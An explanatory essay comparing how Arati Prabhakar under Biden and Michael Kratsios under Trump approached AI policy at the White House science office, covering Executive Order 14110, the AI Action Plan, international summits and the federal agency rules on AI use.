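# Arati Prabhakar and Michael Kratsios on AI: two approaches at the White House science office

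## The White House science office and Prabhakar's approach to AI

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology and coordinates federal agencies' work in both. Arati Prabhakar directed it under Joe Biden from October 2022 to January 2025, when chatbots made artificial intelligence (AI), previously a concern of specialists, a concern of the president. Michael Kratsios has directed it under Donald Trump since March 2025. Both wanted the United States to lead the world in AI. Prabhakar argued that the government had to manage AI's risks for the country to benefit from it, while Kratsios argues that a policy centred on risk holds back innovation, adoption and American leadership.

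### What the office can and cannot do

Congress set up OSTP by statute in 1976. The office cannot regulate companies by licensing products, imposing fines or writing binding rules. Departments and agencies, rather than OSTP, distribute federal research and development money, which was roughly $200 billion a year in 2023. The director's legal duties are mostly to advise and to plan. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires the director to submit a science and technology strategy after each new National Security Strategy. OSTP met that duty in August 2026 with the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026).

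A director's influence therefore depends heavily on the president's attention. Margonelli (2023), in *How does this country do big things?*, asked Prabhakar how an office without statutory power could lead on AI. Prabhakar said its first job was to persuade the White House that AI needed its attention. Its next was to provide "technical ground truth", meaning that OSTP staff explain to the rest of the White House what the technology can and cannot do.

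Other White House officials have often had more authority over AI. Biden put his deputy chief of staff for policy in charge of the council that coordinated AI policy. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, spent eight months steering the departments and agencies that handle AI policy, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy After*. In October 2026, the job of leading AI policy discussions went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). It is therefore hard to infer the science adviser's views from a president's AI policy, or to tell from the adviser's speeches who made which decisions.

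### The two directors

Prabhakar is an applied physicist who has spent about half her working life in government. According to *Her job* (Harvey, 2024), she was born in India, grew up in Chicago and Texas, earned a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology, and then worked on semiconductor research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In 1993, at 34, she became the first woman to lead the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. She then spent fifteen years in Silicon Valley, ten of them as a venture capitalist, and ran DARPA from 2012 to 2017. She told Harvey that technology has no values of its own and that working out the ethics of powerful technologies is part of the work of building them.

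Kratsios worked for the investor Peter Thiel before joining the first Trump administration, where he became the government's chief technology officer and, for a time, acting head of research and engineering at the Pentagon. Between the two Trump presidencies he was a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. He was still OSTP's director in November 2026. In *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, Donovan (2026) disputes an interview Kratsios had recently given as director, and FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026), published on 10 November, also gives him that title.

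The main events are listed below. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. The dates of Trump's orders from December 2025 onward come from the administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Prabhakar takes over OSTP; the office publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
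| March 2023 | Prabhakar shows Biden ChatGPT |
| 4 May 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 AI order) |
| March 2024 | The White House budget office sets rules for agencies' own use of AI |
| 13 June 2024 | OSTP holds its "AI Aspirations" conference |
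| 20 January 2025 | Trump returns to office and revokes the 2023 AI order |
| March 2025 | The Senate confirms Kratsios |
| 23 July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order aimed at state AI laws |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order on voluntary government access to some advanced models before release |
| October 2026 | Clayton takes over the White House AI portfolio |

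### Prabhakar's case for managing risk

In March 2023 Prabhakar took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden OpenAI's ChatGPT. She described the session in a WIRED interview, which Ben's Bites reproduced and Quartz summarised. Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen, a New Jersey native, the National Medal of Arts, so his first prompt was about a lawsuit between New Jersey and his own state, Delaware. He and Prabhakar asked ChatGPT to explain the case as if to a first grader, then to write a Supreme Court brief. The brief looked to her like very formal legal analysis. Biden also saw an AI-generated picture of his dog, Commander, at the Oval Office desk.

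OSTP had published a statement of AI principles five months before the laptop demonstration, so WIRED's account, which goes directly from the demonstration to the executive order, is a little too simple. Biden also had other advisers on AI. Ambrose (2023) reported in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* that he met privately with his council of outside science advisers on 4 April to discuss AI's opportunities and risks. Asked that day whether AI was dangerous, Biden answered, "It remains to be seen. Could be."

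Prabhakar's own view, which she repeated for two years, was that managing AI's risks makes it possible to seize the benefits. Her reason for putting risks first came from medicine. She told O'Brien in *Adviser Calls For AI Safeguards*, an Associated Press interview of August 2023, that she takes a drug every day and cannot predict exactly what it will do in her cells. She can take it because clinical trials established that it is safe enough. Before trials existed, a seller could sell a powder that might cure the buyer or kill them. On this view, testing makes a powerful product usable, and a country that skips it gets less out of the technology.

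Prabhakar used the same analogy to address the problem that nobody fully understands how these models work. Senator Chuck Schumer wanted AI systems to be explainable. She replied that deep-learning systems are opaque by their technical nature, and that people already live with many risks they cannot explain. She expected measures that would be imperfect but would still tell users enough about the systems' safety and effectiveness.

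A drug trial tests one drug for particular diseases, whereas the same language model can give medical advice and write poetry. Prabhakar conceded this difference when Hendrix put the analogy to her in June 2024, and said that a model has to be safe, effective and trustworthy enough for a specific use in a specific system (*A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, Hendrix 2024). The analogy also suggests a stricter regime than the one she helped to build. American law forbids companies to sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but Biden never gave any agency that power over AI models.

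In prepared remarks at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, Prabhakar said the field had made "only the barest beginning" on methods for establishing whether a model is safe (Cuéllar and Prabhakar, *The Future of AI Governance*, 2023). A chatbot builds its answer from statistical estimates of which word fragments best fit the prompt, so good training data helps but doesn't guarantee good output. Developers added guardrails, but users broke many of them within days or weeks of release.

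People could already observe most of the harms she named. She pointed to wrongful arrests of Black people after police misused facial recognition, and to lenders and employers whose software can build old bias into new decisions. She worried about privacy because pieces of data that each reveal little about a person reveal a lot when combined. On security, she talked about users coaxing chatbots into explaining how to build a weapon, and about AI tools that could help design biological threats worse than those in nature. She thought AI could let people do more and earn more at work, but she told Hendrix that some employers were using it to watch their staff in ways that dehumanised the job. She wanted organised labour to help decide how workplaces adopt AI.

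By June 2024 Prabhakar believed that fake nude images, overwhelmingly a problem for women and girls, were the first harm from generative AI to reach a massive scale. She cited "some evidence" of an alarming rise but gave no figures. For a quick response, OSTP and the White House Gender Policy Council called on companies to act voluntarily. She singled out payment processors that were not enforcing their own terms against transactions involving such images. She still wanted Congress to legislate.

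In the Carnegie speech, Prabhakar used the word "catastrophe" more broadly than most people do when discussing AI. She accepted the usual concern about sudden disaster, agreeing that an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological agent could do enormous damage in weeks or months. But she also included two slower processes. Distorted information could erode trust, and even the idea of truth, over years. Biased decisions about jobs and mortgages could do their damage over decades, because parents' lost chances become their children's. This broad usage has a drawback, since a bioweapon and a biased mortgage model call for very different precautions, but it does explain why the Biden administration dealt with weapons and civil rights in one document. She did not mention the danger that an AI system might escape human control, although the order Biden had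 signed two weeks earlier covered it.

### From principles to an executive order

OSTP published the first of the three main instruments, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in October 2022, as Prabhakar arrived. The staff had done most of the work under her predecessors, Eric Lander and the acting director Alondra Nelson. Prabhakar summed up its values as safety, privacy, freedom from discrimination and transparency. The Blueprint was not binding and contained no specific enforcement actions, as Fortune (2023) noted. Binding rules for federal agencies later drew on it.

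The voluntary commitments were closer to Prabhakar's own work. She told Margonelli that OSTP initiated the meeting of 4 May 2023 with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Harris chaired it and told them they had a moral as well as a legal obligation to make their products safe before release. In July those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, publicly committed to measures including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it. Fifteen companies had joined by the autumn.

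Prabhakar told O'Brien that market realities limit how far a company can go, however good its intentions, and that government had to meet its own responsibilities too. This was her reason for moving from companies' promises to obligations, a step Biden took on 30 October 2023.

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is long, and most of it consists of assignments to federal agencies. Its best-known duty on private companies concerned "dual-use foundation models": broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. He directed the Secretary of Commerce to make anyone developing such a model, or intending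 to, report three kinds of information on a continuing basis:

- their training activities and how they protected them against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

Because nobody could measure dangerousness directly, the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, with the threshold set at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would need a million seconds, or between eleven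 and twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, and longer in practice because real clusters run below their theoretical maximum.

Prabhakar described the threshold's purpose modestly, as a way for the government to know when someone was training a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In the same Carnegie speech, she said that MosaicML had spent $450,000 to match the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had cost over $4 million, and that developers were adapting open models to specialised tasks for as little as $100. If a given capability keeps getting cheaper to train, a fixed threshold may not remain useful, because it will cover fewer of the models that have that capability. The order did, however, direct Commerce to update the conditions regularly.

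Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information from businesses. The act let him proceed without Congress, and it suited a disclosure requirement better than a permit system. The order required companies to report their results but not to get approval before releasing a model.

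The civil-rights provisions worked differently. They mostly told agencies to apply existing law to AI:

- The Attorney General was to coordinate enforcement against discrimination by automated systems and to report on AI in sentencing, bail, police surveillance and forensic analysis.
- The housing department was to issue guidance on software that screens tenants, and the Labor Department on hiring by federal contractors.
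- The health department was to plan for automated decisions about public benefits, with notice to recipients and appeals to a human reviewer.

Independent regulators of lending were only "encouraged" to act, and the order gave individuals no new right to sue.

The Blueprint gained practical force when Biden told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to draw on it and NIST's risk guidance in setting minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The practices included human review of adverse decisions and checks for discrimination. OMB's March 2024 policy required agencies to manage risks to rights and safety, disclose their uses of AI and appoint chief AI officers.

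OSTP's own assignments were narrower than Prabhakar's public profile might suggest. The largest was to write, within 180 days, a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, so that suppliers could spot dangerous sequences and suspicious customers. OSTP could only encourage suppliers to follow it, but agencies that fund life-science research then had to require their grantees to buy from suppliers that did. OSTP and OMB also planned a drive to recruit AI specialists. Prabhakar was vice chair of the council on agencies' use of AI, which OMB's director chaired, and one of 28 named members, besides the chair, of the White House AI Council. Commerce held the power to require reports, and its agency NIST got the work on testing methods. NIST also became home to the AI Safety Institute, the federal AI testing centre that later administrators renamed twice. Prabhakar told Hendrix that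 it would need far more money.

### Promoting AI, and the charge of burden

On 13 June 2024 OSTP gathered agency heads and members of Congress in Washington for "AI Aspirations: R&D for Public Missions", which Prabhakar called the other side of the equation. The conference presented seven ambitions for AI in areas such as cancer treatment, weather forecasting and the electricity grid, and the head of OMB talked about better service for people who claim Medicare or disaster relief. Prabhakar was interested in things the market would not deliver on its own. She argued that many of them depend less on chatbots than on models trained on clinical records or weather-sensor data, and that the government has to pay for the research this requires. She complained that Congress had cut federal research spending in the same week that China announced a 10% increase.

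The 2023 AI order also promoted the use and development of AI. It started a pilot of a national computing and data resource for researchers, discouraged agencies from imposing blanket bans on generative AI, and called for giving their staff secure access for experiments and low-risk tasks. Prabhakar also pointed to international rivalry, saying at Carnegie that every country was racing to build AI around its own values and that nobody in her audience wanted authoritarian governments to shape the result.

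Critics still thought the order burdened developers, and the Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal it as a hindrance to innovation. The order's text gives this complaint some support. Companies had to keep disclosing information about their most valuable assets, and Commerce could change the technical conditions that triggered reporting. Cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. Biden also told officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, so developers could reasonably expect more rules. However, the reporting duty for general-purpose models applied only to companies that could afford enormous training runs, and it required them to provide information, much of which a careful developer would already have.

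Prabhakar came closest to a reply when Hendrix suggested that others would put innovation first. She rejected the choice between keeping American values and innovating, and said she wanted to go after the risks and the opportunities equally aggressively. She added that after 40 years as a scientist and engineer, she thought the point of innovation was to make people's lives better. Her reply answers the claim that safeguards and progress are opposed in principle, but it doesn't cover what the reporting would cost a company or how the government would notice if a rule were doing more harm than good.

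Only an act of Congress could make the order's safeguards permanent, as Harvey pointed out in May 2024. Congress did not pass one, and Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office.

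## Kratsios's case against a policy centred on safety

Kratsios took over OSTP two months after Trump revoked the 2023 AI order. Over the following year, he argued against the approach behind it in speeches and interviews. He accepted that AI has risks but objected to building policy around them. He thought doing so reduces innovation and use of the technology and gives officials too much power.

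### From Austin to New Delhi

Kratsios (2025) made the general argument in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*, a speech in Austin, Texas, on 14 April. The speech was about American technology as a whole and mentioned AI only briefly, mostly in lists with fields such as quantum computing and aerospace. He said that the country had chosen to let its progress slow since the 1970s, partly by regulating too much. He also said that "a spirit of fear rather than promise" had led the Biden administration and that it wanted to protect its managerial power from disruption.

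He applied the argument to AI in a 2025 interview with Fox News, while still working on the AI Action Plan. He said Biden's officials had a "fixation" on harms and were reluctant to use AI to make government more efficient. He wanted a "balanced approach" of limiting the dangers and, more importantly, looking for ways AI could improve the country.

Kratsios used harsher language on 30 July, a week after the plan came out, in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank (*Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). He called Biden's team "manically obsessed with existential risk", meaning the risk that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He also described the 2023 AI order as an assault on the industry.

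On 24 September 2025, Kratsios spoke at a UN Security Council debate that South Korea had called on AI and international peace and security. He promised that American national-security uses of AI would meet the standards for privacy and civil liberties in US law. Axios (2025) highlighted his total rejection of international efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". According to the United Nations transcript, he also called social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" ideological fixations that endanger progress.

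Kratsios gave his fullest version of this case on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international summits that began in Britain in 2023. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Much of the speech was a sales pitch for the American AI stack, a package of US chips, cloud services, models and applications offered abroad.

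### Regulation and stagnation

As evidence that regulation caused stagnation, Kratsios compared the America of about 1972 with the America of today. He said in Austin that at the end of 1972 the country had 30 working nuclear plants, 55 under construction and more than 80 planned or on order. In the past thirty years it had built three commercial reactors and closed ten. The X-15 rocket plane still held the speed record for a crewed aircraft, nobody had walked on the Moon since Apollo 17, and the supersonic airliner Concorde had gone out of service.

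Nuclear power is Kratsios's best example, and he used it again in New Delhi as a warning about AI. Safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build, although utilities also cancelled orders because electricity demand grew more slowly than forecast. His other examples fit less well. Apollo and the X-15 were government programmes and ended when the government stopped funding them. Concorde was British and French, though the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land reduced its market.

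Prabhakar's diagnosis fits Apollo and the X-15 better. In Brookings' *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* (2024), she said that the country had spent $800 billion on research and development in 2021, or 3.5% of GDP, and that private companies had driven the growth in that spending. Federal research spending had also risen, but more slowly than the economy. In Austin, Kratsios blamed cheap labour and borrowing as well as regulation, and he wanted the government to spend its research money more inventively, for example on prizes.

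The claim is hard to test on AI itself, because the 2023 AI order lasted less than fifteen months. Within months of its revocation, Kratsios told Fox News that the United States had the best chips, models and applications. Companies had built much of that lead while Biden was president. They might have done even better without the order, and Kratsios told CSIS that the order had made developers fear heavier regulation. That is plausible, since the order left so much to later rules, but he did not name a company that had delayed or dropped a model.

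### Incumbents and poorer countries

The argument about incumbents is that a rule that costs every company the same amount hurts small companies most. Kratsios told CSIS that a technology company worth trillions of dollars probably has enough lawyers to comply with one AI law in California and another in Colorado, while a start-up probably doesn't. This is a good argument against differing state laws, but a weaker one against the 2023 AI order, because its reporting requirement for general-purpose models applied to the richest developers but not to the start-ups competing with them.

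Kratsios's strongest evidence on developing countries was Biden's "diffusion framework", a rule on exports of AI chips. In New Delhi, he said that it had put partners such as India in a second tier. The rule did restrict what other countries could buy, but it was meant to keep powerful chips out of the wrong hands, a goal Kratsios shares, so it doesn't show that worrying about speculative risks harms poorer countries.

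Later in the same speech he named two barriers that developing countries face in addition to those in rich countries. They lack finance for expensive infrastructure and people with the technical skill to put AI to use. Neither barrier comes from safety policy. His remedies were loans and grants through American development agencies, and a new technical branch of the Peace Corps.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had offered a similar diagnosis at the summit's opening but drew a different conclusion. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he said that the future of AI could not be left to a handful of countries or "the whims of a few billionaires". He asked for guardrails and a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries.

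Kratsios told poorer countries that AI rules would leave them behind, but some had argued for rules at the Security Council, according to the United Nations transcript. Sierra Leone's foreign minister said that a few countries and companies controlled most AI development, and that the world needed a governance framework to limit the consequences. Pakistan's defence minister warned that AI without common standards would create new forms of dependency. Both ministers feared that their countries would fall behind without rules.

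### Safety as a pretext for control

Kratsios argues that broad regulation can lead to tyranny because it requires a bureaucracy that centralizes decisions about a powerful technology, and whoever runs that bureaucracy can then use the technology to control people. The danger is real for some kinds of regulation. An office that decided which models could exist would have great influence over what people can ask and read. Russia's representative, who disagreed with Kratsios about the UN's role, raised a related worry at the Security Council. He asked who would decide which uses of AI were responsible, and suspected it would be a small group of Western states.

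Kratsios cited no case in which AI safety policy had led to repression. When he talked to Fox News about AI and surveillance, his example was China, where the problem is that the state uses AI with too few limits on its own power. Prabhakar also criticised China, telling Brookings that its use of AI to control the lives of Uyghurs was horrific.

Many safeguards restrict officials. Biden's rules for federal agencies included human review of automated systems' adverse decisions about people. UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026) reported that Guterres, in New Delhi on the day Kratsios spoke, called for human oversight of high-stakes decisions in justice, health care and credit. He said people must be able to understand such decisions, challenge them and get answers. Rules like these make it harder to use AI for control. Kratsios's warning therefore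 applies best to a system of government permits for AI models, which the 2023 AI order did not create.

### Global governance and national choice

In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He said international efforts are either symbolic or require countries to give up self-determination. He could cite real pressure from abroad. He complained to CSIS that the European Union was pushing American companies to sign its code of practice by threatening them with something stricter and vaguer under its AI Act. However, the EU is a regional lawmaker, and the UN was attempting something much weaker.

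The UN had set up a panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue where governments and others could discuss it. As Guterres described them, neither would license or forbid anything. He told the summit that science-led governance was "not a brake on progress", and that without a common baseline, incompatible policies and technical standards would raise costs and weaken safety. France had made a similar point at the Security Council, Denmark had supported a global framework, and China had said the UN should play the central role.

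Another drawback of staying out is that the United States might not be part of any global agreement on handling AI disasters, as Axios pointed out. National rules cannot fully protect a country from a cyberattack or an engineered disease that starts elsewhere.

Kratsios's alternative was "sovereign AI", in which a country quickly adopts the best available technology and keeps its data within its borders while developing its own companies. He said of the infrastructure American companies would supply, "They build it; it's yours." He thought complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) largely agreed, but recommended that countries spread their dependence across several suppliers and partners.

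Kratsios told CSIS that governments will feed tax and health records into AI models, and that it would be a "huge problem" if the models were not American. Other governments may worry about depending on America for the same reason, which is a difficulty for his offer. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* noted that Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports sought continued American dominance through worldwide adoption of US technology. Kratsios offered encryption and open-source models, which help with privacy and local control but don't guarantee that a future president will keep selling the chips.

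The American rejection of global governance was also less complete than it sounded. The day after the speech, the summit produced the New Delhi Declaration, a nonbinding statement of principles. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted it, including the United States and China. Washington had refused to join the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. Brookings took the change as a sign that the administration might accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing binding rules and new governing bodies.

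### The race with China

Kratsios told Fox News that China was catching up at an accelerating pace, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of large language models. He also said that the United States still led in chips, models and applications. Both claims can be true, but they don't show that American safety policy helped China. In New Delhi he hinted at another cause, saying that American companies could recognise signs of their own innovation in rivals' breakthroughs. If rivals are copying American work, the obvious response is to protect it better, and the 2023 AI order had made developers report how they guarded their models' weights.

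Rivalry with China can justify different policies. Prabhakar used it to argue for public research. She told Brookings that federal agencies spent $3 billion to $4 billion a year on AI research, and she supported a proposal to raise the figure to $32 billion. At the Security Council, Russia's representative warned instead that an AI race without matching work on safety could threaten humanity as the arms race had.

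Kratsios thought rivalry with China justified firm export controls. He told CSIS that the most advanced chips must stay out of China. He also defended letting Nvidia seek licences to sell China the H20, a less advanced chip, saying officials would weigh each application. Chinese companies might still rent computing power in other countries, so he wanted data-centre operators to verify their customers and monitor the scale of training runs. He thought the dangerous runs would be easy to spot because few people spend billions of dollars on one.

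This is close to Biden's instruction that cloud providers report foreign customers who train certain large models. But in the same interview, Kratsios said the 2023 AI order had set "very weird, arbitrary limits" around testing before release. He was willing to treat the size of a training run as a warning sign when the customer might be Chinese, but was much less comfortable with such thresholds for American developers.

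### What he accepts, and what he told Congress in 2023

Kratsios accepts more of the case for safeguards than his best-known lines suggest. In New Delhi, he said that slow adoption was the main thing holding AI back, and that Americans were slow to adopt it partly because they didn't trust it. He called policies that safeguard the public interest "necessary to earn the public's trust", and wanted a national framework to protect children and workers, among others. Prabhakar makes a similar point in her comparison with drug trials.

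He also told CSIS that the federal government had an important responsibility to evaluate whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He objected only to letting that work drive all AI policy. He wanted rules specific to a sector or use, which he contrasted with the EU's single law for AI across the economy. He thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, should regulate AI that diagnoses disease, because the agency already understands diagnostics. His approach differed less from Biden's, since much of Biden's 2023 AI order told existing regulators to apply existing law. According to Cuéllar and Prabhakar, she approved of an April 2023 reminder from four enforcement agencies that using AI did not excuse companies from the law.

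Kratsios had held most of these views before he returned to government. On 18 October 2023, twelve days before Biden signed the order, he testified to two House Science subcommittees as a managing director of Scale AI. Kratsios (2023), in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, recommended "a use case and sector-specific, risk-based approach" that relied on good testing. He wanted stricter tests for medical diagnostics than for software that recommends films, and suggested that the Energy Department's national laboratories assess the risks of frontier models. In July 2025 he repeated his recommendation for a sector-specific, risk-based approach almost word for word, and he still wanted the Energy Department's experts to evaluate weapons risks.

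The setting explains some of the testimony's emphasis. The subcommittees had called the hearing to examine ways of managing AI's risks, and Scale AI sold testing services. Kratsios told them that the company fine-tuned, tested or evaluated nearly all the leading large language models. He also praised a public event that the Biden administration had supported. At the event, held that August, more than two thousand people used a platform Scale had built to try to make eight models produce unwanted output.

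Kratsios's view of Biden's record changed more than his view of risk management. In 2023 he listed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the companies' voluntary commitments as a continuation of earlier AI policy, and he credited the administration with recognising the value of testing. Two years later he described its policy as one of fear. The Blueprint and the commitments had not changed in that time, though Biden's executive order, issued between the two statements, had given him something new to object to.

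His position on international cooperation hardened too. In 2023 he wanted the United States to work through the G7, the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, so that it would not "cede this ground to authoritarian governments". He also counted the OECD's AI guidelines among the first Trump administration's achievements. In New Delhi he gave international cooperation much less credit than he had as a witness, though one can support voluntary guidelines agreed with allies and still reject UN governance.

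### His account of the Biden years

Kratsios is right that Prabhakar talked a great deal about harm. GW Today's *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health* reported her warning of a dark future of discrimination, surveillance and fraud. At Carnegie she paired each promising use of AI with a danger. Safer cars, for example, could lull drivers into complacency. She also put risk first, telling Brookings in July 2024 that the administration had spent 2023 starting to manage risks and that the AI Aspirations project followed from there.

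He also had a fair complaint about delay. In his 2023 testimony, Kratsios cited a Stanford study that found agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements on AI, which came from a 2020 law and two of Trump's orders. The White House budget office had not yet published the guidance it was required to give agencies on using and buying AI. It proposed a policy only after Biden signed the 2023 AI order.

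His charge about existential risk is much less fair. He told CSIS that Biden's team thought the government's only purpose was to reduce that risk. The order did cover models that might evade human control, but Prabhakar spent far more time on wrongful arrests, biased lending and fake nude images, which were already happening. Kratsios also accused the Biden administration of being preoccupied with equity, which contradicts his claim that it cared only about existential risk.

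The claim that Biden's officials were reluctant to use AI in government doesn't fit Prabhakar either. She told Brookings that the point of managing risks was to build "a stable platform so that you can reach for the stars". She wanted new drugs to be designed and approved in months rather than decades, and said faster design would achieve little unless the FDA also changed how it approved drugs. The federal health research agency ARPA-H was therefore preparing a programme in which the FDA, one of the government's most cautious regulators, might use AI models in the early stages of approval, for example to judge whether a compound was toxic.

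Kratsios could have made the stronger criticism that the safeguards slowed agencies down, whatever Prabhakar hoped for. Under the draft policy she described at Carnegie, an agency that wanted to use AI to help decide who received benefits would first have to check the system for discrimination and set up a way for people to appeal. Those steps take staff and time. To show that the safeguards did more harm than good, he would need evidence of useful projects that agencies had delayed or abandoned because of them.

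## What the AI Action Plan removed, kept and added

In his speeches, Kratsios treated Biden's AI policy as something to get rid of. The AI Action Plan, which he helped write, removed some of it, kept much of it, and called for more on biosecurity than Biden had.

### How the plan was made

Three days after revoking the 2023 AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave his advisers 180 days to produce a plan, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. He assigned the work to Kratsios, to David Sacks, an investor who had become his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and to the national security adviser. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, was also serving as national security adviser when the plan came out on 23 July 2025, and the three men signed its introduction.

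Kratsios told CSIS that the incoming administration had debated whether to write another AI strategy. It chose a list of actions instead because it wanted people to start on them as soon as possible. OSTP ran the public consultation. Kratsios had wondered who would notice a request from an office few people had heard of, but it drew 10,000 responses, from AI companies, financial firms, civil-society groups and Hollywood stars.

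The plan contains about 90 recommended actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Agencies had to carry out most of it under powers they already had, because it is not an executive order. Trump signed three executive orders the day the plan was released, on AI exports, permits for data centres and what he called "woke AI" in government. In announcing the plan, the White House (2025) quoted Rubio calling victory in the AI race "non-negotiable" and Sacks warning against "Orwellian uses of AI".

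Kratsios testified on the plan to a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 10 September 2025, according to *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. That month, OSTP carried out the plan's first recommendation by asking businesses and the public which federal rules were hindering AI. A House Science subcommittee questioned him on 14 January 2026, and Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) records the exchanges. Most of the objections below come from that hearing.

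### Civil rights and bias

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. It directs federal agencies to buy large language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also directs officials to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, began under Biden, to check whether they rest on theories of liability that unduly burden AI.

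Cutting words from the NIST framework removes no legal duty. Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. But many organisations look to NIST when deciding what to test. At the January hearing, Representative Brian Babin, a Republican, described the change as removing "bias and discrimination" from the framework, which goes further than the plan's wording. Kratsios accepted the description and said that NIST should focus on metrology, the science of measurement, and that political rhetoric "devalues and corrupts" its work. This is a weak reason for dropping bias, because finding out whether a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with Black faces is a measurement.

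The purchasing rule requires somebody in government to decide which models are objective, and Kratsios himself has warned about officials who gain that kind of influence over AI. The rule does less harm than a general one would because it covers only what the government buys.

Another Trump directive, which told agencies to stop recognising disparate impact, probably matters more in law. Disparate impact is a form of discrimination in which a seemingly neutral practice hurts one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. *Disparate Impact Shift May Prevent EEOC Action On AI Bias* (Ottaway, 2025) reported experts' view that the directive would probably stop the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission from acting against biased hiring software, leaving that to states and private plaintiffs. The commission's 2023 fact sheet on such software is no longer on its website.

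The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* explains why the doctrine suits AI. Many models are so opaque that nobody can tell whether they use race or sex, so their results may be the only evidence of discrimination. The argument is strong, but there was little federal enforcement even before Trump returned to office. One expert told Law360 that the commission "never did anything that we're aware of" after issuing its guidance.

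### The rules for agencies, before and after

The rules for the government's own use of AI show the mixture of change and continuity best, because both administrations wrote them out in full. Biden's budget office, OMB, issued its version in March 2024, which survives as AGORA's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It had two categories:

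- "Rights-impacting" AI was a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services.
- "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

Agencies had to follow minimum practices for both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, plus extra ones for rights-impacting AI. Trump's OMB director replaced these rules on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, with a single set of practices. The new definition covers most of the same areas but leaves out the environment.

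An AI model that an agency uses to decide whether people can keep receiving a benefit was "rights-impacting" under Biden's rules and is "high-impact" under Trump's. The main duties under the two sets of rules compare as follows.

| Duty | March 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system and assess its impact before use | Yes | Yes, and an official must sign to accept the risk |
| Compare its performance across demographic groups | Yes, and reduce harmful disparities | No specific duty, but assess effects on civil rights and monitor for possible violations where feasible |
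| Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them | Yes | No |
| Let people choose a human instead | Yes, where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | No |
| Offer human review and a chance to appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
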